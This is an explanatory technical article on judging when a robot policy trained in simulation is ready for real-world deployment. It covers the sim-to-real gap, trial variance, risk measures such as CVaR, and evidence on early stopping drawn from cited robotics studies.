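# Deciding when a policy trained in simulation is ready for real-world deployment

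## The deployment decision and what simulated trials measure

Many robots learn a policy in simulation before they act in the physical world. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, forces on the gripper) into its next action. A simulator is a program that approximates how the robot and its surroundings would respond to each command and what the sensors would then register. Engineers repeatedly run and adjust the policy in the simulator before loading it onto a real machine. Someone has to decide when the policy is ready for that step, and most of the evidence available at the time comes from the simulator.

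That evidence consists of trials. A trial, also called a rollout or an episode in research papers, is one run of a policy from a starting state until it succeeds, fails or reaches a time limit. The simplest way to score a trial is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the average of these scores is the success rate. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, the score is usually the return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the trial, often with later rewards counting slightly less. According to the web guide *Assessing the Reality Gap*, a success rate is easy to read but doesn't show how a trial failed, while a return carries more detail but can be compared between simulation and the real world only if the reward function is the same in both.

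*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives safety and time as two reasons for training in simulation. A policy that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and a simulated crash damages nothing. Simulation also saves time because many trials can run in parallel and faster than on a physical robot. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in 4,096 simulated environments at once. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot. The physical runs took 40.5 hours and needed a person on watch, while the simulated versions took under a minute. Simulated practice can also make up for scarce real data. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a real arm learned to move a chess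 king from 128 human demonstrations. It succeeded in 18 of 25 trials when the policy had first practised in simulation, and in 2 of 25 when it had not.

### An invented example, and three options

In an invented example, a team has trained a policy in simulation to place parts in a tray with a robot arm, and a program scores each placement from 0 to 100. In fifty simulated trials, the policy averages 96 with a standard deviation of 1.5 (roughly, the typical distance of a single score from the average), and the arm never collides with anything. The team plans to make 10,000 placements a month with the real arm and must decide whether these results are enough to go ahead.

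Even when a policy's scores hardly change from one trial to the next, the team can deploy it, test it further without changing it, or train it more. Further tests can use the same simulator, an altered one or the real arm under supervision. A readiness criterion is a rule for choosing among these three options based on stated evidence.

Sharma, Novoseller and colleagues (2022) studied a two-way version of this decision in *Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies*. Their robot learned to smooth crumpled cloth, and after each round of simulated training, a rule determined whether to stop and deploy the policy or continue training. They point out that a team can deploy too early or train too long.

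Deploying too early risks a false go, a decision to deploy a policy that does not meet the stated requirement. Tangri and Calliess call their version a false promotion. In their setting, each policy accumulates costs as it acts, and the operator sets a limit on the expected total. A false promotion deploys a policy whose true expected cost is above that limit. Because the definition depends on the limit, a team that has not stated how many collisions or misplaced parts it will accept cannot tell whether it has made a false go.

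Needless delay is the opposite error. It wastes time and money, and it can make the policy worse if the team keeps training during the delay. Sharma and colleagues warn that a policy can overfit to the simulator, meaning that it adapts to the simulator's particular look and physics in ways that do not carry over to the real world. Further testing does not carry this risk because it leaves the policy unchanged.

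Testing the policy on the real machine is sometimes the right choice, but it is expensive and exposes the machine to a policy whose readiness is still in doubt. According to Tangri and Calliess, current practice relies either on such trials or on "unquantified judgment". *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robotics competition, describes real trials as the evidence that ultimately matters, but as too expensive and sparse to guide the many choices made during development. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulated scores, so it helps to be exact about what those scores measure.

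### The gap and the sampling error

Write $R$ for the average score the policy would get over unlimited trials on the real machine, and $S$ for the average it would get over unlimited trials in the simulator. Write $\hat S$ for the average the team actually measured. For the invented arm $\hat S$ is 96, and nobody knows $R$ or $S$. The team wants to know how far $R$ lies from $\hat S$, and that distance splits in two:

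$$R-\hat S \;=\; \underbrace{(R-S)}_{\text{sim-to-real gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(S-\hat S)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The equation holds because $S$ cancels, and it is useful because different work reduces each part. Sampling error exists because fifty trials are only a sample of those the simulator could produce. If the trials are independent, its typical size is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials. For the arm that is 1.5/√50, or about 0.2 points, and with 5,000 trials it would be about 0.02. The gap $R-S$ does not depend on the number of trials, so by running more of them the team would estimate $S$ more precisely but learn nothing more about the gap.

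Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, make the same distinction between a true average and the average of a finite number of trials, and they treat the difference between the real and simulated means as a bias. Some of the correction methods they review estimate that bias by pairing real trials with simulated ones. It cannot be estimated from the simulator alone.

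Terminology in this field is inconsistent. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) uses "reality gap" only for differences between the two environments, and "performance gap" for the difference in how well a given policy does in them. The sim-to-real gap in the equation above is this performance gap, except that the paper takes the absolute value and the equation keeps the sign. Separating the reality gap from the performance gap matters in practice because a simulator can be wrong about many things and still leave a small performance gap, if the policy is robust to the errors. Another policy in the same simulator may depend on a detail that is wrong.

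The sign of the difference between simulated and real success rates is worth keeping because simulation can overestimate or underestimate real performance. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), all five policies scored higher in simulation than on a real robot arm given the same 45 object layouts. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilt a real scene as a simulation, simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in all but one comparison. A team therefore cannot assume that its simulator overestimates success and subtract a margin, or assume that it underestimates success and treat the simulated rate as a safe minimum.

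Measuring the real average also introduces sampling error, and real trials are few. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports a puck-pushing policy that succeeded in 91% of 100 simulated trials (give or take 3 points) and 89% of 28 real ones (give or take 6). The measured difference of 2 points is smaller than the uncertainty in the real figure. Transfer clearly worked, but there were too few trials to tell whether the true gap was positive, negative or zero.

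### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues list well over a dozen sources of mismatch. Most of them fall under four headings.

**Contact and friction.** Real materials deform, stick and slip, but simulators use simplified models of this behavior to keep the computation fast. Even when a model has the right form, its parameters may be guesses. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) call friction notoriously hard to measure and set it from typical values for each material. Policies can also learn to exploit contact errors. In the simulator used by Kadian and colleagues, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Policies learned to use the sliding to cut corners through space that no physical robot could cross. All but one of the nine policies had simulated success rates close to 100%, but their real success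 rates varied widely.

**Actuators and delays.** Simulated motors often deliver the commanded force instantly, while real ones have friction, slack in the gears and lag. Yamamori and colleagues had a seven-joint arm trace a figure eight. Its tip strayed from the simulated path by 3.7 cm on average with the motors' factory controller, and by 1.3 mm with a controller that made each motor behave like its simulated counterpart. The arm was custom-built, and Yamamori's group expects commercial robots to start with a smaller mismatch. Such errors can make a walking robot fall. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), a policy trained with ideal, zero-delay motors could not take one real step without falling. A policy trained with a hand-built motor model that the researchers had tuned for more than a week did no better.

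Simulators can also leave out the delay while a policy computes its command. In the simulator behind *Homeward* (2026), physics advances only after the policy has returned its command, so slow computation doesn't hurt a policy's results. When the researchers gave policies observations that were a quarter of a second old, success fell by 15 to 48 points.

**Sensing and appearance.** Simulated sensor data tends to be too clean. Real depth cameras, for example, lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes. In the puck-pushing work, policies trained without simulated sensor noise did noticeably worse on the real robot than policies trained with it.

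**Situations nobody modelled.** *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift's training did not include recovery after a crash, which human pilots manage routinely, and its policy does not take the opponent into account. Its lap times were faster on average than the humans' and varied less, but eight of its ten losses came from collisions, four with a gate and four with the other drone.

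The score itself can also be wrong. *Physical AI* describes a simulated insertion that counts as a success because the part reaches the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. The invented arm's score of 96 could be too high if the scoring program checks a part's position only at the moment of release, because it would miss parts that tip over a second later.

### Distribution shift and domain randomization

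Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The move from simulator to reality is one case, but shift can also happen entirely within the physical world. Swift's perception system relies on the track looking as it did in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues say it can fail if, for example, the lighting changes. Suppose the invented arm passes every real test in its first month, and then a new supplier delivers parts with a glossier finish. The real average $R$ is now an average over the new parts, but the team's tests measured it over the old ones.

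The usual defence is domain randomization, which means training or testing a policy across many simulator settings instead of one. In the standard form that Valassakis and colleagues describe, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay at the start of each training trial. The policy has to cope with all of them, in the hope that the real world falls within the ranges used. These ranges can be wide, as when Yamamori and colleagues varied the coefficient of static friction from 0.3 to 1.6 for a walking humanoid. Choosing them is laborious, since Valassakis and colleagues had between 31 and 67 parameters to set, depending on the task.

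Randomization can work well when the error concerns a quantity the simulator already includes. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), policies for a four-legged robot failed once the delay between sensing and acting exceeded 17 milliseconds. Training with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds raised that limit to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the physical robot. In the same study, randomizing things that did not need it made policies too cautious and hurt their performance.

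Randomization is much weaker against effects that the simulator leaves out. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* distinguishes parametric mismatch, where the equations are right but the numbers are wrong, from non-parametric mismatch, where an effect is missing. *KlaskTron* (2026), which describes a physical platform for competing learned policies, gives an example of non-parametric mismatch. Policies trained with randomization around an idealized motor failed to transfer, while policies trained without randomization on a motor model learned from real data transferred successfully.

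The team with the hypothetical arm could randomize the mass of the parts, the friction of the tray and the delay between camera and motor. It would still need a physical measurement to know whether the real tray's friction falls within the chosen range. If a cable drags on the real arm's wrist and the simulator has no cable, no choice of ranges will account for that drag.

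## How to measure consistency across simulated trials

A policy is consistent when its scores vary little over repeated trials. To measure this, a team first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the policy at one point in training, and turns learning off so that every trial tests the same policy. It then decides what may differ between trials, such as where a part lies or how much noise the camera adds, and holds everything else fixed. Finally, it runs $n$ trials and keeps every score, $x_1$ to $x_n$, because the average alone doesn't show the spread.

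From those scores the team computes the mean $\hat S$, the sample variance $s^2$ and the standard error:

$$\hat S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i,\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat S)^2,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root $s$ is the standard deviation. The scores lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so dividing the sum of squared distances by $n$ would make the variance too small. Dividing by $n-1$ corrects for this.

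The standard deviation $s$ is easy to confuse with the standard error. It describes how much results vary from trial to trial, and running more trials doesn't shrink it. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in the mean, and it halves each time the number of trials quadruples. For the invented arm it is 0.21, so a 95% confidence interval for the simulated mean runs from about 95.6 to 96.4.

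The standard deviation measured from a set of trials is only an estimate. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a measured deviation of 1.5 after 10 trials is compatible with a true one anywhere from 1.03 to 2.74. After 50 trials, the range is 1.25 to 1.87. If a team wanted a true deviation below 2, 50 trials would be enough to show it, but 10 would not. The normal distribution is a rough fit here because the arm's score can rise only four points above its mean but can fall 96 points below it. A long tail of low scores would make these ranges too narrow.

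The formulas also assume independent trials. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated block-stacking test 288 times per policy, but the official test has only 24 starting layouts, so each layout came up 12 times. They note that their confidence intervals ignore this repetition. Twelve trials from one layout give less information about performance on new layouts than twelve trials from different ones.

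### What can vary between trials

**Starting state.** If a policy's scores change a lot with the starting position of the robot or the objects, it handles some situations much better than others. Tests that always start the same way can miss this. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which an arm attempts chains of five tasks, varies the positions of blocks in training but fixes them for testing. When Jiang and colleagues drew the test positions from the training range, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. Small shifts can matter too. To get a steadier simulated counterpart for each real trial, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) averages 20 simulated trials that start at random points in a 2 cm square around the real starting position.

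A simulator can add sensor noise, which means fresh random errors in each camera image or joint reading. If the scores still vary when the starting state is fixed, small measurement errors are enough to change the outcome. If the scores don't vary, the team should check that the simulator is adding noise.

Many policies draw each action from a probability distribution, so they can act differently in identical situations. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran policies repeatedly from the same starts and collected both successes and failures. They also found that an ideal judge that always picks the best of several sampled attempts would raise success from 31% to 48%, so some of the failures were unlucky draws by a policy that could have succeeded.

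**Simulator non-determinism.** A simulator can give different results on identical runs even when every random seed (the number that initialises a program's random draws) is fixed. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators that run on graphics processors by simulating a steel ball rolling down a ramp into a stack of 27 small cubes. Each simulator ran 16 identical copies of the scene in parallel, and the experiment was repeated ten times. Genesis and MJX gave the same result every time. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the final cube positions differed between identical copies by more than 4 cm on average, about twice the width of a cube. The likely cause is rounding. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the sum, and collisions amplify the difference.

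This test covered one task on one graphics card, but it compared the simulations with a real version of the ramp. The simulators that gave the same results on every run were not the most accurate. ManiSkill's cubes ended up closest to the real ones, 2.5 cm away on average, while Genesis's were 4.8 cm away.

Changing the computer can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues ran the same policy from the same start with the same seed on machines with different processors. In one trial they traced, a tiny difference in the simulated physics at the first step affected the camera images by step 54, the robot's actions by step 58 and the success label by step 88. Repeat runs on the same machine were identical. A team comparing two versions of a policy should therefore run both on the same hardware or allow for the extra noise.

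To find out which source dominates, a team can hold one fixed and let the others vary. For starting states, the variance splits exactly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(x\mid \text{start})\big]}_{\text{spread from the same start}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid \text{start}]\big)}_{\text{spread between starts}}$$

The invented arm's scores have a total variance of 1.5² = 2.25. Suppose the team repeats each starting state several times and finds an average variance of 0.25 within a start. The other 2.0 comes from differences between starts, so the team should look at which tray positions score lowest. If the split were reversed, the part's position would hardly matter, and the team would look at noise and the policy's random choices.

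### Training seeds and re-tests

Changing the training seed, unlike repeating trials, produces a different policy, because the seed sets random choices made during training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the data. The spread in results across training seeds measures how reliably a training recipe produces good policies, while the spread across trials measures the consistency of one finished policy. Published error bars can show either. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) ran most simulated tasks 200 times per policy and noted that its uncertainty estimates apply to each individual checkpoint and exclude the randomness of training.

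In recent measurements, the variation between training seeds ranges from negligible to large. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a hovering policy five times with one seed and got five identical policies. Five different seeds gave an average return of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained policies on simulated kitchen tasks with four image encoders, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was 0.18 percentage points for one encoder and 1.74 for another, whose success rate ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%.

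Two or three seeds are rarely enough to estimate the spread accurately. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained with 20 seeds in each of eight environments and checked how precise the average would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. A few seeds can also give similar results by chance, which makes training look more repeatable than it is.

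Policies from different seeds can also reach the goal in different ways. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some peg-insertion policies learned to drop the peg above the hole and catch it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and tended to fail on the real robot. Evaluators who saw only similar simulated scores would have missed this difference.

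The most detailed recent measurement of seed and re-test variation comes from physical trials. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones, and scored 1,340 attempts on a low-cost arm. Each test consisted of ten attempts, one from each of ten fixed ball layouts. Two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. Of 120 repeated layouts, 40 changed from success to failure or the reverse. About 44 would have changed if every attempt had been an independent draw at the policy's average success rate, so success on a given layout was only weakly repeatable. Cowling estimates that two tests of ten attempts must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

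The effect of the seed depended on the type of policy. For ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, four seeds differed about as much as repeated tests of one policy would. SmolVLA, a pretrained model, scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 across four seeds when trained on the same 50 demonstrations. Much of SmolVLA's seed variation came from whether the arm started moving. With 200 demonstrations, its four seeds failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts, but did about equally well once started. With Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, one seed scored 6 out of 10 and another scored 0 in both of its tests.

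Cowling used one task, one arm and one operator, who knew which policy was running. A simulator would remove some of the noise, such as small errors in placing the balls by hand. But it would not remove the chance variation in a ten-trial pass/fail test unless it repeated the same random draws, in which case the second test would add no information.

### Ensemble disagreement and flat training curves

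Two other measurements are often mistaken for consistency. One is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Each network proposes an action for the same camera image, and the spread of the proposals measures the group's uncertainty. This doesn't require finishing or scoring a trial. Disagreement can indicate an unfamiliar situation, but it can also be harmless, as when half the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. The networks can also agree on a bad action, especially if they were all trained in the same flawed simulator.

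A flat training curve doesn't show that a policy scores consistently across trials. The curve plots the average score as training goes on, and each point belongs to a different version of the policy. It can be flat at 50 while half the trials score 0 and half score 100, and it can still be rising while each version scores almost the same in every trial. Stopping rules like the one Sharma and colleagues used for cloth smoothing concern change over training, which score variance at a single checkpoint doesn't measure.

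Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure variability separately over time within a training run, across training runs, and across trials of a fixed policy. They tested five algorithms on simulated control tasks and found that good results on one measure did not guarantee good results on another. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, had the best typical scores, and SAC beat TD3 on every reliability measure during training. After training, however, both did relatively poorly on consistency across trials.

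### The case for consistency

A small spread makes it possible to estimate the mean precisely with few trials. The arm in the invented example needs 50 trials to reach a standard error of 0.21, while a policy with a standard deviation of 15 would need 5,000.

Precision also helps a team tell a real regression from noise. Suppose an updated policy for the arm averages 95 over fifty trials, one point below the old version, with the same standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the difference is √(0.21² + 0.21²) = 0.30, so a one-point drop is more than three standard errors and probably real. With a standard deviation of 15, the standard error would be 3.0, and the team could not tell a one-point drop from chance. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares ways of teaching robots from human demonstrations, applies the same reasoning to training seeds. If scores vary little across seeds and the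 methods always rank in the same order, the differences between methods are probably real.

Measuring the spread can also show whether performance depends on the starting state, provided that the starts cover the range expected in use. If the arm scores between 94 and 98 across the whole tray, it has no weak corner among the positions tested. With only an average of 96, one corner could still have a much lower score.

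Low variance can also be a sign that training has settled. Chan and colleagues observe that scores from training often form two clusters, one near the untrained level and another near the final level. A policy midway between the two may handle some starts and fail others, which gives a wide spread. The spread narrows as the failures disappear, but it is also narrow at the very beginning, when every trial fails, so the variance is informative only alongside the mean.

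### When a consistent policy is a bad one

Choosing the policy with the lowest variance can select the worse one, because variance doesn't measure how high the scores are. If one policy scores 60 in every trial and another averages 95 with a standard deviation of 5, the first has lower variance, but the second scores higher in nearly every trial. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 5²/(5² + 35²) = 2% of the second policy's trials can score 60 or less.

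In published results too, the method with the smallest spread can perform poorly. *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026) trained three methods with three seeds each on a transport task. SAC had the smallest standard deviation, 0.15, but its average return was only 0.73. The best method averaged 11.45 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing the spread by a measure of performance, since higher scores tend to vary more. By that measure SAC is less consistent than the best method, because its deviation is about 21% of its mean, compared with about 3%. Dividing would not help with the policy that always scores 60, because its spread is zero and would remain zero.

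Consistent scores don't imply consistent behavior. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of simulated and real manipulation tests, a policy named DM0 scored zero on all 18 real tasks, so its score variance was also zero, but the robot often moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or step in. Selecting for low variance can even work against success. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured variance across training seeds and found that, for two of the four algorithms it studied, the more successful settings often had higher variance.

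For pass/fail scores, the variance adds nothing to the success rate. If $x$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, then $x^2=x$, and so

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mathbb{E}[x]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

Choosing the policy with the lowest variance in trial outcomes can mean choosing one that almost always fails. A policy that succeeds 4% of the time has the same variance, 0.0384, as one that succeeds 96% of the time. Variance peaks at a 50% success rate, so a policy that improves from 4% to 50% becomes less consistent by this measure. In Cowling's results, a large pretrained model, adapted by changing only 0.07% of its weights, succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, a variance of 0.035. ACT with 100 demonstrations succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts and had a higher variance, 0.069.

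Success rates can vary little between simulated runs simply because they are close to zero. *RoboDojo* tested three policies in simulation on three graphics cards, and their success rates in each category of task had standard deviations of at most 1.1 percentage points between cards. But the best policy in the whole benchmark succeeded in only 8.8% of simulated trials, so low success rates may partly explain the small standard deviations.

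### Combining the average and the spread

There are several ways to repair a variance rule. The simplest is a floor on the mean, where the team considers consistency only for policies that average, say, at least 90. Another is to rank policies by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A low quantile, such as the 5th percentile, is the score that about 95% of trials reach or exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score in the worst few per cent of trials. Chan and colleagues define it as

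$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[X\mid X\le \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of trials that counts as the worst, such as 0.05, and $\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X)$ is the score at that quantile. When many trials tie at the quantile, the calculation should average exactly the worst 5% and leave the other ties out.

Three invented policies show how the measures differ. The first always scores 60. The second scores 90 in half its trials and 100 in the rest. The third scores 100 in 96% of its trials and crashes in the other 4%, scoring 0.

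| Measure | Always 60 | Half 90, half 100 | 96% at 100, 4% at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 95 | 96 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 5 | 19.6 |
| Mean minus two deviations | 60 | 85 | 56.8 |
| 5th percentile | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 60 | 90 | 20 |

Requiring a mean score of at least 90 rules out the policy that always scores 60, but the policy that crashes still passes, with the highest mean of the three. The 5th percentile is unaffected by the crashes because they make up less than 5% of trials. CVaR accounts for them because it depends on how bad the worst trials are.

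Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean also penalises the crashes, but it penalises unusually good trials just as much. If one policy always scores 90, and another scores 90 in nine trials out of ten and 100 in the tenth, the second is never worse. But its mean is 91 and its standard deviation is 3, so it gets 85 under this rule, while the first gets 90.

Chan and colleagues pair CVaR with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. They prefer it to the standard deviation because a few extreme values hardly affect it, and because training scores in particular are often far from normally distributed. The interquartile range is zero for the policy that crashes, so it would be misleading without CVaR. Their measures are also used outside robotics. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses CVaR over repeated trials of each trained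 policy to estimate the worst losses to expect from automated network defenders.

These fixes add no information when scores are pass/fail, because each one then depends only on the success rate. For example, CVaR for the worst 5% is zero for every policy that fails at least 5% of the time. They help only with a graded score, like the arm's 0-to-100 scale, that distinguishes a slightly crooked placement from a collision.

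CVaR also needs more trials than the mean does. In the arm's fifty trials, the worst 5% is two and a half trials, so the estimate depends on two or three scores. Averaging the worst 10% would use five scores but would mix the worst result with milder ones. None of these measures can account for a collision that didn't occur in the fifty trials.

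## Evidence for stopping training once a policy settles

Most training runs improve a policy quickly at first and then level off. One possible rule is to stop training once the policy has settled and move to the real robot. The idea comes from early stopping, a standard machine learning technique in which developers hold back part of their data as a validation set, test the network on it during training, and stop when the results no longer improve. Further training mostly fits the network to peculiarities of the training data.

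The analogy with simulation is imperfect because a validation set normally comes from the same source as the data the network will see in use, while simulated trials come from the simulator in which the policy trained. Flat scores in those trials show that more training would add little in simulation, but not whether the policy has begun to overfit to the simulator. To justify the rule, a team would need evidence that settled policies do well on real robots and that longer training does not improve their performance there.

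### The fabric-smoothing study

Sharma and colleagues ran an early direct test of such rules. They found very little previous work on deciding when to stop training without real-world trials. The closest was a method now known as SPOTA, which stops training once a statistical upper limit on the policy's shortfall across randomized simulators is low enough.

The robot had to flatten a crumpled cloth, 25 cm on a side, by gripping one point at a time and pulling it somewhere else. The score was coverage, the area of the cloth visible from above as a share of its full area. A trial ended after ten moves, or as soon as coverage reached 92%. The policy was a network that learned from camera images to imitate a scripted program, which knew the exact state of the simulated cloth. Each training iteration added ten demonstrations from the program and then updated the network, with a limit of 200 iterations,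 or 2,000 demonstrations.

After every iteration, the researchers computed two signals. One was the average final coverage in five simulated trials. The other was the agreement among five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. For the images in 200 held-out demonstrations, they measured how much the five proposed moves differed:

$$U=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\operatorname{Var}_i\big(a_{ij}(s)\big)\right]$$

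Here $a_{ij}(s)$ is component $j$ of the move that network $i$ outputs for image $s$. A move has $M=4$ components, two for where to grip and two for how far to pull. $U$ is small when the networks output nearly the same move.

Both signals fluctuate, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each before applying a stopping rule. The threshold rule stops training when the curve reaches a preset value. The project page, *Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer* (2022), gives these values as 0.842 for coverage and 0.045 for $U$. The slope rule stops training after the curve has been almost flat for more than 50 iterations in a row or 70 in total, so training continues for at least 50 iterations after the curve first flattens.

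Combining each signal with each rule gave four criteria. The researchers ran four real trials of the policy chosen by each criterion, and four of the policy from iteration 200. The cloth began at about 50% coverage on average.

| Criterion | Iteration | Final real coverage (± standard error) | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated score, threshold | 171 | 0.875 ± 0.051 | 8.75 |
| Simulated score, slope | 153 | 0.868 ± 0.037 | 8.25 |
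| Agreement, threshold | 111 | 0.937 ± 0.004 | 6.00 |
| Agreement, slope | 117 | 0.872 ± 0.032 | 8.75 |
| No early stop | 200 | 0.880 ± 0.048 | 7.50 |

The criteria based on agreement stopped training after 55–60% of the budget. Those based on simulated score let training run for another 36 to 60 iterations, but the resulting policies did no better on the real cloth. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the policy may have kept adapting to the simulator after this had stopped improving its real-world performance.

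### How far four trials can support the rule

The best criterion's policy scored 0.057 higher than the policy from iteration 200. The standard error of that difference is √(0.004² + 0.048²) = 0.048, so the lead is about 1.2 standard errors. With so few trials, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.10 to +0.21. A single bad trial could explain the whole lead. If three of the trials at iteration 200 had matched the best policy's average, a fourth scoring 0.71 would have pulled the mean down to 0.88.

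The other three criteria came within 0.012 of iteration 200, but the standard errors of those differences are about 0.06 to 0.07. The data therefore fit both no loss from stopping early and a true loss of ten percentage points.

Trials ended once the cloth reached 92% coverage, which partly explains why the best policy's scores varied so little. Its standard error is so small that all four of its trials must have reached 92%. A policy that could have flattened the cloth almost completely would have scored about the same as one that could barely reach 92%, because the trial would have ended before the difference showed. The number of moves is a little more informative, but the best policy's advantage there, 6.0 moves against 7.5, is also smaller than its standard error.

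One comparison goes against stopping early. The policy chosen by the slope of the simulated score multiplied the cloth's coverage by 1.57, while the policy from iteration 200 multiplied it by 1.86. That gap is more than two and a half standard errors. However, the reported figures imply that the cloth started flatter for the policy chosen by slope, with coverage of around 0.55 instead of 0.47, so that policy had less room to improve it.

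Sharma and colleagues tuned their thresholds only on simulated data, so the real-world results could not have influenced those thresholds. But they set the coverage threshold close to the best average in earlier data where the scores had already levelled off. A team with a new task would first have to train to a plateau to set its own threshold, which would use up some of the time the rule is supposed to save.

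Longer training in this study also meant more data. The policy at iteration 111 had learned from 1,110 demonstrations and the one at iteration 200 from 2,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time, which can differ from the effect of more data. In simulated tests in *RoboManipBaselines* (Murooka, Motoda and colleagues, 2025), success generally rose with training time, but adding demonstrations often didn't raise it steadily and sometimes lowered it. Results also varied widely between training seeds. On a cable-routing task, one type of policy averaged 73% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that noise in training may explain some of the differences between their criteria. They leave tests on other tasks, other simulators and reinforcement learning to future work.

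The study measured agreement between networks, which can be high while scores still vary widely between easy and hard starts. The researchers collected five simulated scores at each iteration but used only the average. Even if the scores were normally distributed, five would have given a very rough estimate of the spread, since the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The study supports a rule based on score variance only by analogy, because disagreement between networks and score variance may both fall as training settles.

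### Whether longer simulated training does harm

A swarm-robotics experiment gives more direct evidence that it can. In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues, 2016), twenty small wheeled robots had to gather on one of two black patches on the floor. The score was the share of robots on the fuller patch after four minutes. An evolutionary algorithm designed the neural network that controlled each robot. In each of 256 iterations, it tested 100 networks in simulation, kept the best 20 and made 80 altered copies.

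Birattari and colleagues ran the whole design process 30 times and saved the best network at iterations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested each saved network once in simulation and once on the real swarm, for 120 real runs in total. Between iterations 64 and 256, average performance rose in simulation and fell in reality, and both changes were statistically significant. Because the result covers 30 separately designed controllers, it is much less likely than a comparison of single policies to reflect one unusually good or bad network. A tracking system scored the runs and drove the robots to random starting positions, which limited human influence. The researchers still call the finding preliminary because it covers one design method and one task.

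This result supports early stopping but weakens the case for waiting until the policy settles. Simulated performance was still rising after iteration 64, while real performance had begun to fall by iteration 256. A team that waited for the simulated curve to flatten could have missed the best controllers.

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) provide weaker evidence of the same kind in *Rethinking Sim2Real*. They trained navigation policies for three four-legged robots in one detailed physics simulator and tested them in another. For the A1 robot, the drop in success between simulators grew from 7.8 percentage points after 12 million training steps to 27.2 after 50 million. For AlienGo it went from 5.7 to 5.4 and then 8.1, and for Spot from 14.0 to 21.6 and then 15.6. The drop was larger at the end than at the start for all three robots, but it did not always grow steadily. The drop can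 also grow while a policy improves in both simulators, if it improves faster in the one where it trains.

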